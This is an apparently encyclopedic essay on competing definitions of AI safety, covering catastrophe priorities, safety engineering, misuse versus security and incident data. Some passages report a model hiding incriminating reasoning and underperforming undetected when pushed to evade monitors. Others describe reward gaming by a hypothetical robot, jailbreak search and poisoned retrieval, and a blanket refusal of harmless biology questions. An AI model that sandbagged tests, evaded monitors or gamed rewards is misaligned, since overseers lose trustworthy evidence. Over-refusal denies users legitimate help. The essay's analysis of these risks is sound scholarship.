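Nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 800,000 chance from a 1 in 80 million chance when the event has never happened, yet the ranking depends on which is right. Ngo himself warns against claiming that AI safety should be a major priority even if the probability of catastrophe is much less than 1%. He thinks that if the probability were that low, the field's concepts and arguments would probably contain basic confusions that needed to be resolved first. The 1 in 1,000 in the example is already below the level at which he would want to rely on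 such a calculation.

The calculation also compares the sizes of two problems, but a funder needs to know how much a particular project would reduce each one. Suppose one project would halve the everyday deaths and so save 5,000 people. A project on catastrophe would save as many people on average if it lowered the 1 in 1,000 risk by just one part in 1,600, though there may be no way to find out whether it had done so. Some safety research may even raise the risk, for instance by making a dangerous system reliable enough to sell.

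Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that a field that ranked projects by the harm they prevent would not put catastrophe first. For that to be true, either the probability of catastrophe must be tiny or research must be able to do almost nothing about it. They give no figures for either.

### Whether a field needs a stated focus

People who put catastrophe first can accept all this and still doubt that a field open to every harm would rank its projects well in practice. They worry that without a stated focus, the field will drift towards whatever is easy to measure, because researchers need results and get them fastest there.

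Research on adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a model, gives this worry some support. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues observe that most of this research studies one simplified problem, where the attacker may change an image only by a small, mathematically defined amount. This limit makes defences easy to compare, but real attackers don't keep to it. Someone trying to get a film past a copyright detector, for example, can rotate the picture. In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of academic papers, faulty data was the most common topic and undesirable behaviour the least common. That is also consistent with drift, but it is equally what one would expect if faulty data caused more trouble.

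A stated focus on catastrophe might not solve the problem. Researchers can't measure an extinction that hasn't happened, so they have to use substitutes, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge, and these can become ends in themselves just as easily. The focus would at least give critics grounds to ask how a test relates to catastrophe.

### The dispute in 2026

When Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, forecasts of AI catastrophe were about systems that did not yet exist. Developers now report severe risks in models they already sell.

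The change began with biology in 2025, when several companies strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, according to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as capable of helping people make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its next threshold, which concerns new weapons, but found this much less clear than before. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". It also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents.

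A model crosses that next threshold if it lets a well-resourced team design and deploy a new weapon without the extremely specialised expertise this would otherwise require. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, emphasises how much Anthropic's conclusion depends on evaluations that people have to run. These evaluations take time, and Anthropic released another version two months later.

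On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity ability in a forthcoming model called Astra. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world systems without human help. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public with stronger protections and confirmed in *Safety overview* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

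"Cannot rule out" means only that tests did not exclude a dangerous ability, and it gives no probability for the expected-harm calculation. Even a confirmed ability leads to catastrophe only if someone wants to use it, gets past the safeguards and succeeds in the physical world. There is some evidence on the first condition. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The scientists may have had innocent purposes. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic explains that sophisticated actors exploit this ambiguity by disguising dangerous tasks as ordinary research. The company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones.

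The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio et al.) reports that models have overtaken PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently get round the models' safeguards. It also estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A dangerous ability that a company now restricts with filters could therefore be available without them within a year.

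The gap between "present" and "catastrophic" has narrowed less for loss of control. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection. This makes part of Bostrom's story testable, which partly answers Danaher's objection. But the model was mostly following instructions to evade its monitors, which is still far from hiding its own goals and waiting to act on them. In OpenAI's other tests, it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Bengio and colleagues regard behaviour that undermines human control as both a practical obstacle to testing and an early warning.

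Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticized a field concerned with catastrophes from future systems, but the view now depends much less on the systems being future ones. An engineer who tests whether Astra will refuse to attack a power company is studying a severe risk from an existing model, so she does not need to assume that her results will carry over to later systems. This change does not affect the case of the patient with poor English, because the worse answers he receives were already a present harm, though not a catastrophic one.

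## The view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering

Some researchers think AI safety should be safety engineering applied to AI. Someone who certifies railway signals or radiotherapy machines takes one system, in a stated use and setting, and asks whether its risk is acceptable, rather than starting with every harm the technology might do or with the worst one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this view the Engineering Conception. They find it in the work of Weidinger and colleagues, who in 2023 proposed a system-safety approach that could bring research on AI ethics and AI safety together. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that, to be distinct, the view has to mean more than wanting to reduce harm. It must hold that work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering.

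### Safe for a stated use

Habli's definition of AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk adapts one that engineers have used for decades. The older definition appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as the circuit that stops a factory press when a hand is in the way. The first edition of the standard's definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), limited harm to injury and damage to people's health, including damage caused indirectly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) reports the newer wording, which also counts damage to property or the environment as harm in itself.

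Under either wording, an AI system can be called safe only for a particular use. Habli defines use to include the software and devices around the system, the physical surroundings, the people who work with it, and pressures on them such as a shortage of staff. A tool that is safe on a well-staffed ward may therefore be unsafe on an understaffed one, even with the same code.

### The method, worked for a triage tool

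Suppose a hospital wants an AI tool for its emergency department that suggests how urgently a doctor should see each new patient, based on the patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure. A nurse at the desk can overrule the suggestion. The safety team first writes down the intended use: walk-in adults at this hospital, with a nurse always at the desk.

Next, the team looks for hazards. One obvious hazard is the tool giving a low score to someone having a heart attack. To find others, engineers can use failure mode and effects analysis, in which they go through the parts one at a time and work out how each could fail and what would follow. For example, a blood-pressure cuff might send no reading, and the tool might treat the blank as normal. Engineers can also use fault tree analysis, in which they start with a harm, such as a death in the waiting room, and work backwards to the combinations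 of events that could cause it. Safety engineering of this kind goes back to the 1940s and includes work on military technology and the Apollo missions, according to *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024).

Both methods mainly identify parts that can fail. System-theoretic process analysis, which the engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed later, examines who controls what and what information they use to do it. It could identify a hazard that arises even when every part works, such as nurses who stop overruling the tool on a busy night because it is right so often.

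Then the team estimates the risk. Say 200 people a year walk in with a heart attack. The tool underrates one in ten of them, the nurse fails to correct a quarter of those errors, and a fifth of the patients whom both miss are seriously harmed by the wait. The yearly number of patients harmed is

$$200 \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{5} = 1.$$

The nurse's figure is the easiest to get wrong. If the team measured it by watching nurses who worked without the tool, it doesn't describe a nurse who has just seen a reassuring score. Some heart attacks are also hard for anyone to spot, so the tool and the nurse will tend to miss the same patients. If the nurse fails to correct three quarters of the tool's errors, three patients a year come to harm. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, organisations commonly deceive themselves in this way, by multiplying low failure probabilities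 for separate components, sometimes on the manufacturer's word, and ignoring the result because it is so small.

IEC 61508 recommends designing hazards out where possible, then adding guards, then informing users. To design out the hazard, the hospital could have the nurse rate each patient first and let the tool move people up the queue but never down. As a guard, it could give everyone with chest pain an ECG within ten minutes, whatever their score. Training nurses to recognize the cases the tool misses comes last, and it depends on them remembering the training when they are tired.

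The team cannot calculate whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but engineers have rules of thumb for judging it. One is to compare the system with whatever it replaces. The tool passes this test if nurses working alone would have missed enough heart attacks to harm two patients a year. Another is to ask whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. By that rule, the hospital must still add the heart tracing if it is cheap, even though the tool already performs better than the nurses.

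Finally, the team writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular application in a particular setting. The practice began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago, according to Fearnley and Habli. The hospital's case might cite tests on old records and a trial in which the tool scored patients without anyone seeing the scores. It would also list its assumptions, including that a nurse will be at the desk. If the hospital later cuts the night nurse, the safety case fails because that assumption is no longer true.

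### Accidents in which nothing broke

The best argument for treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering comes from accidents that testing individual components would not have prevented. When Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence of its safety. The MAX version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots. *Unsafe at any AUC* uses this case and that of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s while overconfident operators and regulators discounted the reports.

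Its AI example resembles the triage tool. A widely used American system picked out patients for extra care by using the cost of their past treatment as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the system underestimated their needs, even though its developers had explicitly worried about bias. The mistake was choosing to predict costs, so the system could have scored perfectly on a test of how well it predicted them.

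Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws on Leveson to argue that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A face-recognition system can be accurate and still be used to persecute a minority. AI weather forecasts for aircraft are sometimes wrong, but pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes, so a wrong forecast seldom endangers anyone. A hospital with an imperfect triage tool can likewise make triage safer by improving the desk, the staff rota and the heart tracings, without waiting for a perfect model.

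### Borrowed standards

Safety engineering standards can also carry legal weight. IEC 61508 has versions for particular industries, such as ISO 26262 for cars, and Fearnley and Habli note that compliance often serves as evidence that a company has met its legal obligations. AI safety has few rules of its own with similar legal weight.

However, AI has inherited less from safety engineering than this view suggests. ISO/IEC acknowledges that mature functional-safety standards don't currently cover the use of AI, and that some forbid it. Under these standards, engineers check software against a specification, but a machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data. If the data leave out an important case, the model is wrong about that case. If the model keeps learning in use, it drifts away from the version that the engineers tested. BSI, the British standards body, says that a fuller series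 of guidance is in preparation. Comments on a committee draft of one part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026.

The numbers show how much the standards ask for. Under the 1998 edition of IEC 61508, nobody may claim that a single safety system called on only occasionally will fail less than once in 100,000 demands. The hospital would struggle to show anything near that limit. Suppose it buys a much better triage tool, and wants to be 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than one heart attack in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing $n$ heart attacks in a row without a miss would be $(1 - 1/1{,}000)^n$. The hospital needs enough patients to bring that chance down to 5%:

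$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1{,}000}\right)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 3{,}000.$$

At 200 heart attacks a year, that takes fifteen years without a miss. Records from other hospitals would shorten the wait if their patients were similar. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 patients. Engineers can support such claims about a simple device by reasoning from its design and the known failure rates of its parts. They can't yet do that for a large neural network, so they depend much more on testing.

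### Whether a model can be safe by itself

If safety depends on use, it is odd to call a model safe before anyone has used it. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes this argument mostly about misuse. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link. The model that drafted the email has no access to that page, so it could refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all.

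Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in the scanners that check incoming email. They argue that someone can always misuse a model, so testers who attack it before its release should stop asking whether misuse is possible and find out what attackers are becoming able to do, which would let others prepare. They would also prefer outsiders to do this work, since a developer has little reason to look for a harmful capability it cannot remove.

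They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make because they are wrong whatever anyone does with them. They also think their argument applies less strongly to accidents, and that studying the model makes sense when the worry is bad medical advice. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way don't help anyone decide where to put a particular measure.

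Cullen's position is the better guide to practice, and the phishing example is weaker than it was. A model that only drafts an email lacks the context to recognize phishing, but one that also builds the web page and collects the stolen passwords has enough. A careful criminal can still divide the job among several accounts. On biology, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the only way to ensure a model never helped bioterrorists would be for it to refuse all bioengineering requests. Anthropic's initial block on biology questions in Fable 5 supports their point about the harm to innocent users, though the company judged the block worthwhile for a time.

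Open-weight models pose a harder problem for their argument. When someone runs a model on his own computer, no company monitors his account, and he can remove any filter around the model. Protection then depends on both whatever safeguards the developer managed to build into the weights and outside defences, such as mail scanners and controls on laboratory supplies, and neither is enough alone.

### How "safety" has stretched

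Fearnley and Habli borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam to describe how far talk of AI has moved from the engineers' baseline. Haslam used the term in 2016 for how ideas about harm come to cover more and more. For example, researchers in the 1970s used "bullying" for deliberate, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The word later spread to new settings, such as offices and the internet, and to milder acts, including ones that were neither deliberate nor repeated.

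Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has also broadened, to include injustice and extinction. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called for an "expansive" definition, listing harms that ranged from car crashes to poor working conditions for people who help build AI. The term has also been extended to milder harms, from trauma and burnout to low mood, loneliness and compulsive scrolling. Fearnley and Habli think the technology is partly responsible. People writing safety rules for reactors didn't have to consider intimate conversations with depressed teenagers, because a reactor's control system can't hold them.

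Fearnley and Habli think a wider concept of safety would make developers say which harms they mean. They think it would also lead people who assess a system's risks to consider more of its effects and how they combine, and to find the trade-offs sooner. The drawbacks include overload and quarrels. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Some researchers who work on reliable systems don't want to be associated with the philosophical movements behind the concern with extinction. Fearnley and Habli take no side, and ask people to be explicit about which concept they use.

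Safety engineers' own definition of harm was also changing, as the revision of the definition in IEC 61508 shows. Some of the harms that AI safety has expanded to cover still fit the engineers' definition. If the triage tool underrates the needs of patients who speak poor English, some of them will wait too long and die, and even the strictest engineer would call that a safety problem. A chatbot that is curt with the same patients wrongs them, but this falls outside the engineers' definition unless it damages their health.

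### What the view would leave out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that an engineering definition excludes the philosopher who studies the danger of power-seeking AI. They argue that it also excludes other accepted research, including attempts to estimate the probability of that danger, philosophical work on what AI should be aligned with, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training.

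Some of these topics would still count as AI safety on this view. Leveson's account of system safety, as Dobbe quotes it, includes political processes, the attitudes of managers, and the "certification and licensing of critical employees and systems", so a licensing scheme for large models fits easily. Asking how an agent might come to seek power is a kind of hazard identification, and breaking the danger into steps with a probability for each looks much like a fault tree. The philosophy of what AI ought to value is harder to fit in, though it could help engineers who have to decide what is acceptable.

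But the more broadly "engineering" is defined, the closer this view comes to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, which counts any research aimed at reducing harm as AI safety. A narrow definition excludes useful work because of its method. The view works better as a requirement that anyone who calls a particular system safe should name the use, the harms and the evidence. A company selling a triage tool should have to meet that requirement, though a philosopher can do AI safety without meeting it.

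A deeper difficulty is that traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of harm from an autonomous agent, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out. A brake may fail, but it doesn't recognise a test and behave better because of it. A safety case relies on tests, and a model that can deliberately underperform without detection, as GPT-6 Astra could when pushed, makes those tests less reliable. Engineers would need a new kind of evidence, perhaps from inside the model, before they could make a safety case for such a system in the usual way.

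*Unsafe at any AUC* goes further and rejects questions about existential risk from hypothetical future AI, arguing that risk arises from components interacting in specific, real systems. That is a sound reason to distrust precise forecasts about machines nobody has designed, but a poor reason to refuse to consider existential risk at all. Safety engineers pride themselves on finding hazards before the first accident, and the paper itself attributes past disasters partly to a failure to imagine what could go wrong.

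### Acceptable risk without a fixed use

The triage tool has one purpose, whereas a general-purpose model may write poems, prescriptions and computer viruses. Habli observes that developers often deliberately avoid defining a purpose for such a model. A hospital that builds on one can define the purpose itself, but it usually can't inspect the model or its training data well enough to judge how likely harm is.

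Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He applies what Leveson calls "the curse of flexibility". Software lacks the limits that physical materials place on engineers, so people keep adding to it until nobody understands what it should do or must not do. For many safety-critical jobs, he would use a simpler model built for the purpose. For triage, that is sensible advice if the simpler model performs about as well. If it misses more heart attacks, more patients will die, even though the hospital has a clearer safety case.

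*Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes a similar argument using the example of a metal rod. Engineers can rate the rod for a certain load, temperature and length of time, and it then passes or fails for a given job. A language model has no such rating, so the post calls any model unsafe if its developer releases it without a standard and a statement of what it is for. One commenter objected that the rod in a car is exactly as strong whether or not a standard exists. That is true, but without a standard the seller has no basis for claiming that the rod is safe.

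No single acceptable failure rate could cover everything a general-purpose model does. At a billion conversations a day, a fault that occurs once in a million conversations occurs a thousand times a day. That would be tolerable for a wrong battle date but not for a usable nerve gas recipe. A developer can still set limits for particular hazards, and treat public release as a use whose kinds of user are foreseeable. The thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI apply to biological and cyber abilities are a start, but they mostly mark when a model needs stronger safeguards and leave open how much risk is acceptable with those safeguards in place.

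The hospital is better placed than the developer to set the limit for inadvertent harm because it knows its patients and nurses. It would then write its own safety case for triage and rely on the developer for evidence about the underlying model, including notice of any change. Without that notice, an update could replace the model the hospital spent years testing, and the nurses could not tell from their screens.

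## Whether deliberate misuse belongs to safety or to security

The hospital's safety case for its triage tool covers heart attacks that the tool might miss by mistake. An employee with a grudge could also alter the tool to give everyone with chest pain a low score. Under the broad definition, preventing both kinds of harm is part of AI safety. Some researchers would use "safety" only for preventing mistakes and treat deliberate tampering as a matter of AI security.

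### Safety as the prevention of accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". It says that public discussions often call reducing this risk "AI safety".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the running example of a robot that cleans offices. The designer may give it the wrong objective, such as a reward for seeing no mess, which it could earn by switching off its own vision. The objective may also be right but impractical to check each time, since the robot can't ask the staff about everything it is about to throw away. Or the robot may learn badly, for instance by trying out a wet mop on an electrical outlet. In each case the robot does something nobody wanted, and the designer can look for the fault in the objective, the supervision or the training.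 If the robot fetches a laptop because a thief told it to, its only fault is obeying him.

Amodei and colleagues didn't quite restrict safety to accidents, though they are often cited for doing so. They expressed strong support for work on security and listed both attacks and abuse under the heading "Related Problems in Safety".

Lin, Sun and Shroff draw the boundary explicitly in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", and AI security as its resilience to "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". They accept that a broad sense of "safety" can be useful in public debate, but argue that it makes it harder to match a danger with the right technique, and for funders and regulators to see what they are paying for or requiring.

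They illustrate the difference with messages sent over a noisy line. Suppose a hospital computer sends a drug pump a dose of 25 mg with a checksum of 7, the sum of the digits. If interference turns the 25 into 75, the digits add up to 12, so the pump rejects the message. But a person who wants to hurt the patient can send 75 with a checksum of 12, and the pump will accept it. A better checksum would catch more kinds of interference, but the attacker could compute that too. To stop him, the hospital needs a code that depends on a secret key.

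### What changes when somebody is trying

The hospital could be 95% confident in its triage tool after 3,000 heart attacks without a miss only because heart attacks don't change in response to the tool. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) treats adaptive attackers as the main difference between security problems and safety problems. Accidental failures stay fairly stable over time, so engineers can estimate their frequency from past data, apart from the occasional freak event. Attackers, however, change their methods and look for the weakest point. A failure that would happen by accident once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls its trigger.

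Suppose that an odd phrase makes the hospital's medicines chatbot drop its refusals, and that ordinary users type it by chance once in a million conversations. With 100,000 conversations a year, the hospital can expect one accidental failure a decade. A poisoner who knows the phrase can get past the refusals on his first try, and if he posts it online, everyone who reads it can do the same.

He doesn't have to know it in advance, either. If each new wording he tries has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

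$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n,$$

which comes to 63% after 10,000 attempts and 95% after 30,000. A program could make that many attempts for him. A real attacker would probably need fewer, because he learns from near misses, unless the hospital noticed and closed his account. Either way, the hospital's old failure rate is no guide to what he can do. Security engineers therefore tend to plan for the worst case they can find.

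A defence can also be rated differently for safety than for security. Qi and colleagues point out that training a model to refuse, or filtering its output, reduces accidental harm even though attackers regularly get round both. For example, a filter that a determined poisoner can bypass may still stop a chatbot from mentioning a lethal dose to a patient who only asked about sleep. A security researcher may care that an attacker can get past a refusal even when the resulting bomb recipe is useless, because the same defence will have to hold when later models can produce better recipes.

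Nuclear policy offers a precedent for separating safety from security. Countries negotiated the two separately, and they developed different laws and different ways of sharing information. Qi and colleagues also mention a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that expressly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA funded that work elsewhere. So the accident-only view is workable, at least for awarding grants. But the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested in 2023 that its safety and security communities would benefit from working together more, which weakens the nuclear precedent.

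### Attacks on a system, attacks using a system, and harmful design

Much of the argument over misuse conflates attacking an AI system with using one to harm others. An employee who tampers with a triage tool does the first, and a man who asks a chatbot how to poison a relative does the second. In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues call the first "security" and the second "abuse". Their example of the first is a criminal who fools a face-recognition system, and their example of the second is a criminal who trains a system to break into websites.

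Systems built to do harm are a separate case, which Hoffmann (2025) calls "harm by design" in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. Their developers and users therefore usually want the same thing. Hoffmann's examples include autonomous weapons, which an army may use lawfully, and shopping sites accused of rigging their search results to favour their own brands.

One crime can involve more than one of these. If the chatbot refuses the poisoner and he tricks it with a carefully written prompt, he has attacked the system in order to misuse it. Hoffmann finds that attacks on AI systems often work this way.

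The distinction exposes a gap in the accident-only view. Suppose the poisoner asks his question in plain words and the chatbot answers. He intends the harm, so it falls outside Lin, Sun and Shroff's definition of safety. But he hasn't attacked the system's data, algorithms or operations, so it also falls outside their definition of security. In their discussion, they put deliberate misuse under security. Yet in their summary of the risks from chatbots, they class avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" as safety and preventing the generation of malicious code as security.

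Harmful design fits even worse under security. Lin, Sun and Shroff explain security as preserving a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A program built to write computer viruses could do very well on all three, for example by encrypting its customers' details and staying online.

One could repair the view by broadening "security" to mean protection from every malicious person, which is roughly how governments use the word. But this would give up the precise technical definition that was supposed to be the view's advantage.

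Qi and colleagues have a better way of sorting these cases than Lin, Sun and Shroff, who ask only one question. Qi and colleagues ask both whether a measure is meant to protect the system or the people around it and whether there is an adversary. Refusing to help the poisoner protects people around the system, which Qi and colleagues regard as the traditional aim of safety, and it has to work against an adversary, which requires the methods of security.

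### The case for counting misuse as a safety problem

The simplest argument for the broad definition is that a fatal dose kills the patient whether a poisoner or a careless nurse gave it. Supporters of the accident-only definition can reply that hospitals leave careless nurses to managers and murderers to the police. That reply is fair for investigating deaths but less convincing for releasing a model, because the developer makes one decision that exposes people to both accidents and misuse.

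*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a 2025 analysis of 499 publicly reported incidents, found that most of them harmed people who had not interacted with the system. Warnings and instructions for users therefore can't protect most of the victims, whether the cause is an accident or an attack. Because the analysis covers both, its finding doesn't settle whether misuse belongs to safety or to security.

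A second reason to count deliberate misuse as a safety problem is that the same weakness can lead to accidents and enable attacks. If the chatbot treats every document it retrieves as reliable, it may repeat a wrong dose from an outdated leaflet or from a forged one planted by an attacker. Training it to check where a leaflet came from would help in both cases. But the remedies sometimes conflict. Lin, Sun and Shroff warn that training a model to withstand attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and that making its workings easier to inspect can help attackers as well as engineers.

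Intent is also often mixed or unknown. Qi and colleagues recall Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which people provoked into offensive remarks out of curiosity or for fun. Hoffmann describes intent as a spectrum from pure accident to obvious crime. Some developers in between never thought about a harm, and others recklessly ignored one that was easy to foresee. Outsiders rarely know enough about a company's internal decisions to tell these cases apart.

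The same difficulty is more acute for the chatbot's developer. Someone who types "How much of this drug would kill an adult?" may be a frightened parent or a poisoner, and the developer has to choose a response without knowing which. If one team worked only on helping parents and another only on stopping poisoners, each could improve its own results by making the other's worse.

The choice of term can also cause problems in legislation. Qi and colleagues imagine researchers who call for rules on "AI safety" and assume these will cover attacks. Legislators who are used to separating safety from security might then write rules that cover only accidents.

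On balance, the broad definition is right to include deliberate misuse, because whoever decides whether to release a system has to consider accidental and deliberate harm together. But the accident-only view is right that the two need separate tests. Anyone who tests a safeguard should say whether the test involved ordinary users or people trying to beat it, because a good result with one group is no evidence about the other.

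### How much of the harm is deliberate

Hoffmann's figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Georgetown's CSET, where she works, had already studied more than 200 incidents from the database in detail, and she used them to identify six ways AI leads to harm. She then tested the list on a new random sample of 200 incidents.

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example from Hoffmann |
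|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| Misuse | A user does harm against the developer's wishes | Forum users cloned celebrities' voices for hateful recordings |
| Attack on the system | Someone exploits a weakness in it | Users' prompts got ChatGPT to explain how to commit crimes |
| AI failure | The system makes errors or gives biased results | Arkansas software miscalculated home care for over 19% of recipients |
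| Failure of human oversight | People fail to catch or overrule a bad output | Staff upheld over half the cheating flags from software that flagged 97% of English tests |
| Integration harm | A working system suits its setting badly | Starbucks scheduling software left staff with unpredictable hours |

The first three are intentional and the others unintentional. AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, far more than any other mechanism. In another 48, Hoffmann could tell that the incident involved either harm by design or misuse, but not which, because outsiders didn't know which model was behind it. The totals add up to more than 200 because an incident can have several causes. Most of the incidents came from unintentional mechanisms, but Hoffmann classed borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise, which raises that count.

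In a larger count, based on the AI Incident Database's automatic classifications of 988 incidents, 560 (57%) were classified as unintentional, 416 (42%) as intentional and 12 as neither. This weakly confirms Hoffmann's result, since both counts draw on the same database.

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline*, the share of reported AI incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and so did the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents.

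That may partly reflect what people choose to report. The database depends heavily on journalism, and a faked video of a celebrity is more newsworthy than a bad staff rota. The incidents were also sorted by a language model. Its developers say that it agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but two experts reviewed only 10 incidents in the pilot study in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

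People sometimes quote a more even split from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Of the 1,480 risks described in enough detail to classify their causes, it classified 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The frameworks left intent unclear for the rest. These are shares of the risks people have written about, not of what has happened, and each risk counts once, however likely or severe it is.

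Slattery and colleagues also use "intentional" in an unusual sense, to describe the expected result of pursuing a goal, even when an AI system is pursuing it. Harm from a model that deceived its developers to achieve a goal could therefore count as intentional, whereas the broad definition treats such harm as inadvertent.

These figures are enough to show that a field limited to accidents would leave out a large part of the recorded harm, and that one limited to attacks would leave out more. None of them measures how common each kind of harm is in the world.

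### Nudification

"Nudification" apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The person who uploads a classmate's picture acts deliberately, but how far the provider shares the blame depends on what it built. A company that advertises an app for undressing people has designed it for harm, while one that releases a general image generator without safeguards may never have wanted such pictures but could easily have foreseen them. The victim usually can't tell which kind of tool produced the image, and Hoffmann couldn't tell either in many of her 48 unresolved incidents.

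She reports dozens of these cases in the database, overwhelmingly involving women and girls. The ability to generate images dates from around 2017, but incidents surged when the apps became widely available online, which suggests that easy access caused more of the harm than any advance in the technology.

Traditional security measures would help little here. Nobody has broken into the purpose-built app, and keeping intruders out would mainly protect its customers. For the general image generator, the useful measures are ones safety researchers already work on, such as removing sexual images from the training data and making the system refuse such requests. The lack of these safeguards is a design fault even when the user intends harm.

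Hoffmann suggests prohibiting tools made to do unacceptable harm. The European Union has done this with nudification apps. Its ban, which also covers AI-generated sexual images of children, began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Legislators added the ban to the EU's AI Act through an amendment that came into force in July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The British government said in February 2025 that it would make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for making such images of children.

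Banning a tool lets the authorities act before a user chooses a victim. A ban will probably work better against a company that sells an app than against someone who modifies an open-weight image model at home.

### The renamed institutes

Two governments have dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, but neither change follows the distinction between safety and security that Lin, Sun and Shroff propose.

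When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, The Independent reported. On 14 February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute. The UK government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would run a new criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

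The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the government mostly cut subjects in the institute's remit that were not central to its work. But critics, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, voiced deep concern in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

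Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. The institute's idea of security therefore includes unintended harm by AI systems but leaves out bias, though Lin, Sun and Shroff would call both safety problems. The government seems to have sorted risks by how much they threaten the country, regardless of intent.

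The institute's later work fits that reading fairly well. The AI Security Institute has compared the cyber abilities of open-weight and closed models, and found recent open ones 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It has also published research on how well chatbots persuade people, which goes well beyond crime. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But it has no legal power to make companies hand over models, so it relies on their goodwill, as it did before it was renamed.

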